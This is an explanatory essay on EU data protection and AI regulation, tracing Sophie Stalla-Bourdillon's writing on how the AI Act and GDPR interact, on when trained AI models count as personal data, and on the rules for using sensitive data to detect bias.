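# Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon on how the EU AI Act and the GDPR fit together

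## Stalla-Bourdillon's work and the two laws' ideas of risk

Two European Union laws cover most uses of artificial intelligence that involve people's data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the processing of personal data since May 2018, whatever technology is used. The newer AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems as products, much like the EU's rules on toys or machinery. Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon, a professor of IT law in Brussels, writes about the AI Act mostly from the perspective of data protection law.

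Stalla-Bourdillon teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) and co-directs its Brussels Privacy Hub, a research centre that works with companies, policymakers and NGOs. Stalla-Bourdillon held the chair in IT law and data governance at the University of Southampton until 2022 and is still a visiting professor there. According to a profile on the website of CPDP, a data protection conference, Stalla-Bourdillon was principal legal engineer at Immuta for six years and editor-in-chief of the journal *Computer Law and Security Review* for almost a decade, and is now the journal's Honorary Editor. VUB's profile still lists both of those jobs as current, but it is probably out of date. The Immuta job is relevant to Stalla-Bourdillon's interest in technical controls, because the company sells software that controls who inside an organisation can see which data.

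### Where each law starts

The GDPR starts from data. It applies when someone processes personal data, meaning information about a person who is identifiable: someone could single that person out by means that they are reasonably likely to use. Anonymisation ends identifiability and takes the data outside the GDPR. Pseudonymisation replaces names and other identifiers with codes but keeps the extra information that can restore them, so whoever holds that information still holds personal data. (Whether a trained AI model contains personal data is a harder question, and it is partly a question about risk too.)

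Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, who decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. Every controller has to follow the principles in Article 5, including lawfulness, purpose limitation and data minimisation, and has to respond when people ask to see, correct or erase their data. These duties apply however risky the processing is, so a florist's customer list comes under the same principles as a hospital's patient records.

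How much the controller must do to comply does change with risk. Article 24 requires measures that fit the likelihood and severity of the risks to people's rights and freedoms. Article 25 applies the same idea to the design of systems, and Article 32 applies it to security. Under Article 35, a controller whose processing is likely to create a high risk must first write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which describes the processing, its risks and the planned safeguards. Article 9 gives the strictest protection to special-category data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion, and large-scale use of such data always requires a DPIA.

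EU lawmakers are making the GDPR slightly more risk-based. Pliauškaitė reports in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, a newsletter column for privacy professionals, that on 24 November 2026 the European Parliament voted to exempt mid-sized companies from keeping records of processing that is unlikely to create a high risk. The Council still has to approve the change.

The AI Act assesses risk by looking at the AI system and the use its maker intends for it. It bans a short list of practices and imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device or a machine (Annex I), or because its intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes uses in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties. A chatbot's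 maker, for example, has to ensure that users know they are talking to a machine. The great majority of systems are subject to hardly any duties.

The AI Act also defines its own roles. The provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, covering risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Some deployers of high-risk systems must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) under Article 27 before first use.

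Both laws measure risk by likelihood and severity, but they are less alike than this suggests. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The GDPR does not define risk, though its recitals refer to risks to "rights and freedoms" and list many examples, from identity theft to people losing control over their own data.

| | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What brings the law into play | Processing personal data | Marketing, putting into service or using an AI system |
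| What sets the level of risk | The nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing | The system's intended use, or its role in a regulated product |
| Who makes the judgement | The controller, case by case | Mostly the legislator, in advance and by category |
| What applies when risk is low | All the principles and rights | Very little, mainly transparency |

An AI tool can fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category even when its use involves high-risk processing under the GDPR. For example, a hypothetical recruitment agency buys a tool that pulls dates, job titles and qualifications out of CVs and puts them into a standard form, without scoring or ranking anyone. Hiring is on the AI Act's Annex III list, but Article 6(3) exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task and do not profile people, so the tool is probably not high-risk. If the agency runs it on two million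 CVs, many of which mention a disability, a church or a trade union, that is very likely large-scale processing of special-category data, and the agency needs a DPIA before it starts.

If the vendor adds a feature that ranks the candidates, the tool becomes a high-risk AI system, however many CVs the agency feeds it. The vendor is then the provider and the agency is the deployer. The agency is also a controller under the GDPR, and the vendor is probably its processor if it hosts the data. If the vendor built and tested the ranking feature entirely on invented CVs, the GDPR would not apply to that work, but the AI Act's duties for providers would still apply in full.

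Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, EU data protection law, including the GDPR, continues to govern personal data processed in connection with the Act. The article has two reservations, one for the Act's rule on using sensitive data to detect bias and one for reusing personal data in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under an authority's supervision. Recital 63 adds that classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under data protection law. A customer can therefore break the GDPR by using a CV-ranking tool even if the vendor has done everything the AI Act requires, for example because the customer had no lawful basis for processing the CVs.

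### Risk or rights

People who write about AI regulation often contrast a "risk-based" approach, which concentrates duties where harm is most likely or most serious, with a "rights-based" one, which gives everyone the same entitlements however likely harm is. Stalla-Bourdillon and Pablo Trigo Kramcsák, another researcher at VUB, mention this contrast in *ChatGPT and lawful bases for training AI*, a short article from July 2023, a year before the AI Act became law. They list it among several live debates about AI risk, including whether rules should be general or sector by sector, and write that amid these debates "the relevance of data protection law can't be overlooked".

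That sentence is neutral between risk and rights, and its legal claim is modest. Few lawyers would deny that the GDPR applies to personal data in AI systems, and Article 2(7) of the AI Act has since confirmed it. Stalla-Bourdillon and Trigo Kramcsak then make a stronger claim, that compliance with data protection law "should be a priority" for systems that constantly take in and give out all kinds of information. They want the assessment to start with the GDPR's core principles, from lawfulness to accountability. Their reason is the amount of data such a system consumes, whereas the AI Act's main test is the system's intended use. The principles they name also apply to controllers at every level of risk. Stalla-Bourdillon's starting point in 2023 therefore seems to have been closer to the rights-based end, though the article does not reject risk-based rules.

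History gives this some support. Future of Privacy Forum's *Why data protection legislation offers a powerful tool for regulating AI* points out that legislators created data protection law in the 1960s and 1970s in response to computers and the prospect of "thinking machines", and that the first existential legal challenges to large language models came under it. One would expect a think tank that specialises in privacy to rate privacy law highly, but the early challenges are a matter of record. In spring 2023, before there was an AI Act to enforce, Italy's data protection authority got ChatGPT taken offline in the country for several weeks.

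Stalla-Bourdillon's next public appearance on the subject was on 8 October 2024, at the yearly symposium of the Brussels Privacy Hub and the Future of Privacy Forum, which was devoted to fitting the AI Act into the EU's other data laws. Marcu, Rovilos and Şerban (2024), in *Brussels Privacy Symposium 2024*, record that Stalla-Bourdillon and Rob van Eijk, the Forum's managing director for Europe, gave the closing remarks and shared takeaways and reflections on the future of data protection, but do not report what the two said. The arguments below come from the other speakers, and there is no evidence of whether Stalla-Bourdillon agrees with them.

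Several of those speakers thought the word "risk" itself causes trouble. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor at the time, agreed that it can be a "false friend", because organisations under the GDPR assess what their data processing does to privacy, while the AI Act concerns the harm an AI system might cause. Niels van Dijk of VUB argued that "risks" and "rights" come from different legal traditions, and that neither judgments nor official guidelines have explained what a "risk to rights" is. Rights also serve to check concentrations of power, he added, so an account of individual harms misses part of their purpose. Laura Caroli, who worked on the AI Act as an adviser in the European Parliament, gave a more practical explanation. She called the Act product safety law that turned into a "hybrid", and recalled that the negotiators included more experts in product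 safety than in fundamental rights.

Maryant Fernández Pérez, of the European consumer organisation BEUC, argued at the same event that this approach leaves rights with too little protection. She objected that the FRIA is too narrow, leaving out areas that matter to consumers, and she criticised the role of technical standards. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, told the symposium that if a company follows the official standards, its system is presumed to comply with the Act, and the authorities have to prove that it does not. Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, by contrast, controllers must be able to demonstrate compliance. The objection about standards is the more serious of the two, at least for someone who has lost a job or a loan to a faulty system, because it affects every high-risk system whose provider follows the standards. Caroli responded to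 the objection about the FRIA that getting it into the Act at all was an achievement, and that it does cover public authorities, banks and insurers, where abuse can do great damage.

Stephan Geering, then at the education technology company Anthology, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the AI Act is not risk-based enough. The Future of Privacy Forum's report on the following year's symposium, on 14 October 2025, summarises his argument. Because the bans are narrow, most companies end up either in the high-risk category, with very heavy duties, or outside it, with minimal ones. He expects firms to try hard to stay out of the high-risk category, and products such as AI companion bots may get too little oversight. He would have liked a general clause requiring every AI developer to take measures in proportion to the risk.

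"Binary" slightly exaggerates, since the Act also has transparency duties and separate rules for general-purpose models, but the gap is real. The clause that Geering finds missing also looks a lot like Article 24 GDPR. A companion bot processes intimate conversations, which are personal data, so the GDPR already requires the company behind it to take measures in proportion to the risk. The best argument for Stalla-Bourdillon's insistence on data protection law is probably that it applies to the large class of systems that the AI Act hardly regulates. But the GDPR does not apply where no personal data are involved, and it puts its duties on whoever controls the data, who is often not the developer. Speakers at the 2025 symposium called the two laws complementary, which is true only where the GDPR applies.

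### The timetable and the missing guidelines

For now the GDPR is doing more of the work than the lawmakers of 2024 intended. The AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, entered into force on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, instead of 2 August 2026
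- 2 August 2028 for systems in Annex I products, instead of 2 August 2027

These dates are fixed. The Commission had wanted to tie the delay to the readiness of standards and other support, but the final text dropped that mechanism, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Employment is among the fields that move to December 2027, as the National Law Review notes, so the agency with the CV-ranking tool has another year before the high-risk duties apply, though its GDPR duties already do.

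The delay did not change the AI Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the rules on marking synthetic content.

The Commission has also promised guidelines on how the two laws fit together. It is writing them with the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. They do not appear to be out yet. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) expected them "later this year". Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, wrote in June that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of 2026. Fazlioglu's (2026) *EU AI Act*, an overview of the two laws' overlaps last updated on 28 October, does not mention the publication of either version, and neither does Pliauškaitė's round-up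 of 3 December. Fazlioglu and Pliauškaitė could both have missed a draft for consultation, but probably not a final text.

According to an EDPB legal officer whom Roccia quotes, the guidelines will cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. They may allow an organisation to combine its DPIA and FRIA in one document. Slides from a 2026 conference session, *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, raised the question of whether the guidelines would come out before lawmakers had finished amending the two laws. The AI Omnibus is now settled, but the GDPR Omnibus proposal of November 2025 (COM(2025) 837), which would change the definition of personal data, is still before the Parliament and the Council. Guidelines issued this winter could therefore need revising soon afterwards.

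## When an AI model counts as personal data

If a trained AI model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not govern the model itself. The company that owns it can store, copy and sell it without needing a lawful basis, and nobody can demand that the company erase their data from it. The AI Act may still apply in full, since its duties depend on what a system is for. The GDPR would still cover the training data and any personal data that users type in or get back. But whether the model itself counts as personal data matters a lot, because companies keep models for years and pass them to each other.

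Whether an AI model counts as personal data depends on identifiability. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, the question is whether the controller or anyone else has a way of identifying the person that they are reasonably likely to use, given objective factors such as cost, time and technology. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a means does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and work that the risk of identification is insignificant. The ruling left unclear how small the risk has to be and whose means count.

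### Identifiability as a risk

Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Identifiability, as a Data Risk*, treats identifiability as a likelihood rather than a fixed property of a dataset. The likelihood depends on who might try to identify people, what else they know and what obstacles they face. Good safeguards can make it very small even if the original data still exist, but nothing can make it zero.

Stalla-Bourdillon starts with two properties taken from methods for de-identifying health data. Data are distinguishing if they pick out one person or a small closed group. They are available if someone relevant can get further information, such as a name or address, and link it to the data. A customer number is distinguishing for everyone who sees it, but available only for people who can access the customer list.

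Three CJEU judgments show how the properties work together. In *Breyer*, German federal websites logged visitors' IP addresses. After a cyberattack, the website operators could ask the authorities to get the subscriber's name from the internet provider, so the addresses could be personal data for the operators. In *Scania* (2023), vehicle identification numbers were personal data for repairers who could link them to owners, and indirectly for the manufacturer that supplied the numbers. In both cases the Court looked at what the holder, or the next holder, was expected to do with the data.

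*IAB Europe* (2024) concerned a string of characters that records a web user's choices about advertising and consent. Many users can have the same string. The Court considered it enough that someone could combine the string with an IP address, and did not ask whether anyone could use the IP address to find a name. Stalla-Bourdillon argues that this was because advertisers were going to use the data for profiling, and that where profiling is expected, data is personal if it can distinguish one person from another. She calls this a "functional" definition of personal data because it depends on the potential for harm.

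This reading is neat, but it is a reconstruction of the Court's reasoning. Stalla-Bourdillon acknowledges that the Court cited *Breyer* in *IAB Europe* without distinguishing the two cases. The Court also found that IAB Europe could require its members to provide identifying information, which might have satisfied the older test anyway.

If this reading is right, a recruitment agency that replaces the names on CVs with codes and then uses AI to rank the candidates is still processing personal data, because it is profiling people it can tell apart.

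Stalla-Bourdillon mainly criticises the Court for considering only the data's intended recipients. A sound assessment would include attackers too. The UK's data protection authority, the ICO, does this with its "motivated intruder" test, in which the assessor imagines a reasonably competent outsider with no prior knowledge who wants to identify someone.

National authorities have paid more attention to attacks and to proof. In 2023 the French authority rejected a claim by Doctissimo, a health website, that it had anonymised its quiz data. Doctissimo had hashed users' IP addresses, turning each into a fixed string of characters, but without a secret key, so it could run every possible address through the same function and see which one matched. Doctissimo objected that nobody had demonstrated a risk of re-identification, but Stalla-Bourdillon concludes from the case that the party claiming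 anonymity has to prove it.

In the same year, the Italian authority rejected a much better documented claim of anonymity for THIN, a database of patient records from family doctors, because it thought patients could still be singled out. Stalla-Bourdillon finds this rather restrictive. Under 2014 guidance from the EDPB's predecessor, anonymity can be established either by dealing with the risks of singling out, linking and inference, or by thoroughly evaluating the remaining identification risk.

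Stalla-Bourdillon concludes that a uniform EU approach "may be on the verge of emerging". Under that approach, controllers would not have to destroy the raw data, and pseudonymised data could become anonymous with enough further safeguards, but not where someone plans to profile people. She is right to be cautious, because in the THIN decision an authority applied a stricter test, and she accepts that much depends on agreeing what a thorough evaluation looks like.

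### The EDPB's test for models

The Irish authority asked the EDPB in September 2024 whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, answers no and sets out a test:

1. If the developer designed the model to provide personal data about people in the training set, it is not anonymous. An example is a model fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice.
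2. For any other model, the authority asks how likely it is that someone could extract personal data about those people directly from the model.
3. It also asks how likely it is that someone could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident.
4. The model is anonymous only if both likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data went into the training.

Looking inside the model matters because training can leave information "absorbed" in its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A filter that stops a chatbot from giving out phone numbers reduces the risk that people will extract personal data by querying it, but may offer no protection against someone who has a copy of the parameters.

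The assessment covers the means available to the controller and to other people, including unintended third parties who get access. The EDPB accepts that an internal model which only employees can reach may need less testing than one that anybody can download. Useful evidence includes efforts to keep personal data out of the training set, and differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. Developers should also test the model against known attacks, such as membership inference, an attempt to establish whether a particular person's data were in the training set. Passing these tests shows only that the model resists the attacks tested. If the authority is not convinced by the developer's documents, it can find a breach of the accountability principle.

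Practitioners had hoped for more definite guidance. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Lölfing counts 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in the EDPB's opinion, and expects national authorities to take different approaches.

### Is storing a model processing?

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority (DPA) had taken the opposite view on large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots. The first thesis of its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) is that merely storing an LLM is not processing under the GDPR, because LLMs do not store personal data.

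The Hamburg DPA's argument is partly technical. An LLM breaks text into fragments called tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model stores numbers that represent how fragments relate to each other, not the name itself, and the same fragments help to form many other words. The DPA's legal argument is that everything the CJEU has treated as personal data, from exam answers to vehicle numbers, points to a specific person, while these fragments and their relationships do not. On this view, if the stored information does not "relate to" anyone, there is no need to ask by what means someone might be identified. The paper cites a similar view from Denmark's authority, which compares a model to a statistical report.

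Researchers have got LLMs to reproduce training data. Hamburg's data protection authority responds that a plausible output may match the training data by coincidence, and that checking usually requires the original data, which developers rarely publish. It adds that extracting training data takes expertise and may be illegal in Germany, so it may not count as a means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone.

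In *A critical assessment of EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, Stalla-Bourdillon and Rossi (2025) call the claim that storing a model never amounts to processing personal data "unfounded" and argue that the EDPB had to reject it. They probably have Hamburg in mind, since the claim closely matches its first thesis. They also defend the Opinion against the charge of vagueness, arguing that it strikes a balance because it leaves room for using state-of-the-art models in low-risk applications and for anonymising unlawfully trained models.

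They are right about "never". Hamburg's point about fragments would also apply to a text file on a disk, which can contain personal data even though it is stored as numbers that mean nothing one at a time. The EDPB similarly says that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. Hamburg replies that a key can restore all of an encrypted text, whereas nothing restores all of an LLM's training data. That is true, but it doesn't help a person whose phone number the model does output.

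The argument about effort is better, but it can only show that extraction is unlikely in many cases. Hamburg objects that the $200 cost of one attack, which used 25 million queries, leaves out the expertise and the work of comparing the outputs with nine terabytes of text. However, the expertise and work required can decrease. Hamburg also advises organisations that run their own LLMs to take measures against extraction, which is sensible but hard to reconcile with the thesis that the models contain no personal data.

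Another weakness of the EDPB's "case by case" test is that it may give the same answer for nearly all of the largest models. If the risk has to be insignificant for every person, a model trained on much of the web will hardly ever pass. Germany's federal authority seems to agree. Roccia quotes its view that complete anonymisation of AI models is "generally not reliably possible".

How much the disagreement matters depends on who holds the model. Suppose the vendor of a CV-ranking tool trained an LLM on two million real CVs, and a recruitment agency sends queries to the model over the internet. A woman whose CV was in the training set asks both companies to erase her data.

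The vendor has both the model and the CVs. It can give the model the first half of her CV and compare the output with the original, so most of the obstacles Hamburg lists disappear. If the model supplies her phone number, it fails the EDPB's test, and the vendor has to deal with the model as well as the dataset. Hamburg's view would let the vendor delete the CV, filter the outputs and leave the model alone. The EDPB's answer is better here because anyone who obtained the model could still recover her number.

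The agency does not store the model, so the dispute hardly affects it. If a query brings up the woman's phone number, both authorities would treat the output as personal data. The dispute matters more if the agency downloads the model. Hamburg would hold that data protection law does not apply to the copy on the agency's server, while the EDPB would ask whether personal data could be extracted from it. The EDPB also considers the means available to "another person", so the vendor's ability to recognise the woman's CV might make the model personal data even in the agency's hands.

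### EDPS v SRB

Nine months after the Opinion, the CJEU ruled on whether data is personal for one organisation because another can identify the people it relates to. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had put Spain's Banco Popular under resolution in 2017. It later collected comments from shareholders and creditors and sent them to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment carried a random 33-character code, and Deloitte had no access to the data that linked the codes to people. Some of those people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The EDPS agreed, the General Court partly annulled that decision, and the EDPS appealed.

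On 4 September 2025 the CJEU upheld the appeal but rejected the idea that pseudonymised data are automatically personal for everyone. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Between Nuance and Caution*, draws two conditions from the judgment for such data not to be personal for a recipient. The recipient must be unable to undo the safeguards, and the safeguards must prevent it from identifying people by other routes, such as cross-checking with other data. The SRB still had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their data, because that duty arises when the controller collects the data, and the SRB could identify the people concerned.

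This gives the agency with a downloaded model an argument, though a difficult one. The agency does not have the vendor's training data, but it probably has its own database of candidates and could check the model's outputs against that.

Stalla-Bourdillon calls the judgment "not surprising", which is fair for the general principle. Before the ruling, however, she had suggested that the data should remain personal for Deloitte if the Court gave weight to a "feedback loop", in which Deloitte's work would flow back to an agency that knew who had written the comments. The Court accepted that the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte. She still thinks one could argue the opposite, since the Court also held that the right perspective depends on the circumstances.

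*Between Nuance and Caution* warns against a test based on subjective judgements that ignores statistical disclosure control, the established methods for releasing data without exposing individuals. It also warns against a formal definition that plays down singling out where it can do harm, especially in profiling. The article repeats the complaint that the Court overlooked attackers, and asks regulators to address the omission.

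### The dispute over the definition

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025 (COM(2025) 837) would amend the GDPR and other laws. It would add to the GDPR's definition of personal data that information is not personal for an entity that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The information would not become personal for that entity merely because a potential later recipient could identify the person. A new Article 41a would let the Commission specify, in implementing acts, when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain entities.

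There is a reasonable case for this, since much of it restates *EDPS v SRB*, and a company that cannot tell whose data it has will struggle to answer those people's requests. *Context Is Not a Loophole*, in the newsletter digidata, calls much of civil society's early criticism "legally poor". It argues that if lawful anonymisation becomes too unattractive, controllers will keep processing personal data under heavier and more opaque arrangements, which does not help the people concerned.

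In *Déjà vu in data protection law*, Stalla-Bourdillon (2025) objects mainly that the Commission left out the Court's qualification that pseudonymisation may "effectively prevent" identification, depending on the circumstances. Without it, a company might claim that its data are anonymous because it lacks the skill to identify anyone, even if it poorly protects the data from people who have that skill. It might also ignore its own role and purpose, even when it is profiling people or working on a controller's behalf.

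The sentence about later recipients is also hard to reconcile with *Scania*, where the repairers' means of identifying people made the vehicle numbers indirectly personal data for the manufacturer. In the CV example, an agency that could not identify anyone from the downloaded model might fall outside the GDPR for that model, even if it planned to pass the model to a company that could identify people.

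*Déjà vu in data protection law* compares the proposal with several other laws and finds it weaker than the main American tests, two of which come from HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

| Test | What takes data outside the rules |
|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | The holder cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use |
| HIPAA Safe Harbor | The holder removes 18 listed identifiers and has no actual knowledge that the rest could identify someone |
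| HIPAA Expert Determination | A qualified expert finds the risk that an expected recipient could identify someone "very small", and documents why |
| California | Nobody can reasonably link the data to a consumer, and the holder takes protective measures, publicly promises not to re-identify anyone and binds recipients by contract |

The comparison is a little unfair because it compares a few sentences of a definition with rules that include procedures, and the implementing acts could supply some procedures too. Stalla-Bourdillon also concedes that Expert Determination appears to cover only the expected recipient's means of identifying people. But the American tests require someone to take steps before the rules stop applying to the data. The most serious objection to the proposal is that, under the Commission's wording, a recipient that cannot identify anyone would have no duties unless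 a contract imposed them.

In their response of 10 February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS welcomed much of the wider package, but the National Law Review describes "marked unease" about the new definition. According to *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026), they feared that implementing acts would in effect let the Commission change the scope of data protection law, and insisted that independent authorities, supervised by the courts, should apply the definitions. The Council rejected the Commission's approach in a file dated 20 February.

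According to the same article, the courts have also been cautious. In February the UK Court of Appeal ruled on a cyberattack against the retailer DSG that affected more than 5.6 million payment cards. For most cards the attackers got only the number and expiry date, and DSG argued that these were not personal data in the attackers' hands. The court held that DSG had to protect them regardless. In France, the Conseil d'État agreed with the national authority that health databases covering millions of coded patients were not anonymous, because someone with ordinary spreadsheet software could reconstruct individual patients' care.

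Stalla-Bourdillon also notes that the Commission agreed draft guidelines with the EDPB on sharing search data about a month before it proposed the Digital Omnibus. Those guidelines are stricter than the Omnibus proposal because they take unintended third parties into account and treat technical changes to the data as indispensable.

LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (July 2026) reported that the Council's compromise text had dropped the new definition and that its future in the negotiations with the Parliament was uncertain. For now, the existing definition applies, as the CJEU interprets it.

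The EDPB has meanwhile accepted part of the Commission's premise. Its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) allow the same data to be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. They offer a "contextual" approach, which considers what each relevant organisation could do, and a "simplified" one, which ignores those differences. The draft was open for comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The law firm Freshfields reads the draft as tying identifiability to whether someone can distinguish a person from others and so treat that person differently. Stalla-Bourdillon has made a similar argument about profiling since *Identifiability, as a Data Risk*.

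## Data governance and the use of sensitive data to detect bias

The datasets used to develop a model often count as personal data, whether or not the finished model does. Article 10 of the AI Act sets separate rules for the data used to develop high-risk systems. It covers the training data from which a model learns, and the validation and testing data that developers use to adjust and check it. If a system does not involve training a model, the rules cover only the testing data.

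According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, providers must manage these datasets in a way that suits the system's intended purpose. They must consider where the data came from, how to clean and label them, what they are supposed to measure, and what is missing. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the setting where people will use the system. If the datasets contain personal data, the GDPR's principles apply too.

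| Article 10 AI Act | GDPR principle | How well they fit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the data's origin and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection | Purpose limitation | Knowing the original purpose helps to judge whether reuse is lawful, but does not make it lawful |
| Relevance | Data minimisation | Well |
| Representativeness | Data minimisation | The provider may need data on more people, or more facts about each |
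| Few errors | Accuracy | Mostly well, though the GDPR also protects the one person whose record is wrong |
| Examination for bias | Fairness, and the protection of special-category data | The test may need data whose use Article 9 GDPR prohibits in principle |

Data minimisation causes less trouble than one might expect, because the GDPR requires data to be "adequate" as well as limited to what is necessary. A dataset with hardly any older women is not adequate for checking how a CV-ranking tool treats them. Adding a few thousand well-chosen CVs would help the vendor in the earlier example more than adding another million from young men. Article 10 lets providers combine datasets to meet its requirements.

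Purpose limitation is harder to satisfy. People send in a CV to get a job, not to help a software company build a product. Article 10 requires the vendor to consider that original purpose, but the GDPR governs whether the new purpose is compatible with it. A vendor's records of where its data came from could therefore comply with the AI Act and also show that it had no right to use the data.

"Data governance" seems to mean something different in two Brussels Privacy Hub working papers that Stalla-Bourdillon co-wrote in 2025 than it does in Article 10 of the AI Act. Article 10 concerns what a provider does with the datasets behind its own system, whereas EU data governance law usually means the rules on sharing data between organisations, above all the Data Governance Act of 2022. She wrote *Giving EU data governance law a second life?* with Bárbara da Rosa Lazarotto and Pablo Trigo Kramcsák.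 The second paper, by the same three and a fourth colleague, responds to the Commission's call for evidence on its Data Union Strategy, a plan to make more data available. The Cyber & Data Security Lab, a VUB research group, lists both papers in *2025*, its review of the year, and neither has the AI Act in its title. Stalla-Bourdillon seems not to have published anything devoted to Article 10 or bias testing, so the arguments about them below are other people's.

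### Why a bias test needs sensitive data

EU anti-discrimination directives protect six characteristics: age, gender, disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. All of these except age and gender are also special-category data. A company can therefore test for bias by age or gender without an exception to Article 9 GDPR, but it needs one to test for bias by ethnic origin.

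A system that leaves out ethnic origin can still be biased, because other data can correlate with it. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, gives an example based on a real Dutch case. An agency looks for students who falsely claim to live away from home, using their age, type of education and distance from their parents' house. Any of these might correlate with ethnic origin, and the agency can only find out by comparing them with data on the students' ethnic origin. The auditors in the real case had no such data, so they tested for bias against groups outside the protected categories.

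Before the AI Act, the main exception to Article 9's ban on processing sensitive data was explicit consent. Van Bekkum doubts that consent works in many situations, because the company usually has much more power than the person it asks. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* also notes that an organisation may have the ethnicity data it needs and still be unable to develop a non-discriminatory system.

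### The original rule

Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems "exceptionally" process special-category data, where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It set six conditions:

- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- (b) Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the provider uses state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
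- (c) Only authorised people with confidentiality duties have access, and the provider strictly controls and documents that access.
- (d) No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- (e) The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- (f) The provider's GDPR records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have worked.

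Most of these repeat GDPR principles in a stricter form. Van Bekkum thinks that "strictly necessary" is a demanding standard too. In *Schecke* (2010), the CJEU found a measure unnecessary because it could imagine others that intruded less on people's rights. Van Bekkum concludes that a provider has to specify which biases it is looking for and how, and should use a sample if that is enough. This is difficult because the AI Act does not define bias and lawyers have no settled method for deciding when a measured bias amounts to discrimination. Technical standards did not help at first. Davenport, the convenor of one of the groups drafting them, marked Article 10(5) as "not being standardised currently" in the 2025 slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*.

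Van Bekkum's main criticism is that the rule covered too little. It applied only to providers, although deployers know whom they use a system on and what the results are. On his reading, it also covered only biases in the training, validation and testing data, not those that come from the algorithm or the way people use it. The rule was also limited to high-risk systems, which do not include dating apps. In 2023 the Netherlands' human rights institute told the dating app Breeze that it could and must change its algorithm to prevent discrimination, but Breeze could not have used the rule to test the result.

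### What the AI Omnibus changed

The AI Omnibus replaced Article 10(5) with a wider rule in a new Article 4a. The first paragraph of Article 4a repeats the old rule almost word for word, and the second extends it to more companies and systems.

| Who may rely on Article 4a | For which systems | Must they look for bias under Article 10? |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | High-risk AI systems | Yes, once the high-risk duties apply |
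| Deployers | High-risk AI systems | No |
| Providers and deployers | All other AI systems and models | No |

The test is strict necessity in every case, and all six conditions apply. The EDPB and the EDPS had asked for this test in January 2026, according to National Law Review. The second paragraph covers only biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, the same biases that Article 10 requires providers to look for.

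According to Recital 9 of the adopted *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), deployers can also cause harmful bias, and such bias can arise in systems outside the high-risk category, such as some tools for assessing applications for public permits. Breeze could now rely on the rule if it met the conditions.

The second paragraph does not mention datasets, so a deployer can probably examine a system's decisions in practice. If van Bekkum's reading of the old rule carries over to the first paragraph, the provider of a high-risk system has less freedom here than its customers. That would be odd, and regulators may well avoid it by reading the first paragraph more broadly. Neither paragraph allows permanent monitoring, because the company still has to delete the data.

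EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the Omnibus "weakens or complicates" the safeguards on special-category data. The six conditions are no weaker than before, but many more companies can now collect such data, and no authority has to approve the collection first. Each company records its own reasons for collecting the data, and perhaps nobody will read them until something goes wrong.

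According to recital 9, Article 4a should apply from the AI Act's general application date in August 2026, so that providers can prepare for the duties for high-risk systems that apply later.

### Whether the rule is enough on its own

Article 4a applies "in addition to" the GDPR. This could be read to mean that a company also needs one of the grounds in Article 9(2) GDPR, such as explicit consent. Article 4a would then add six conditions but give no permission of its own.

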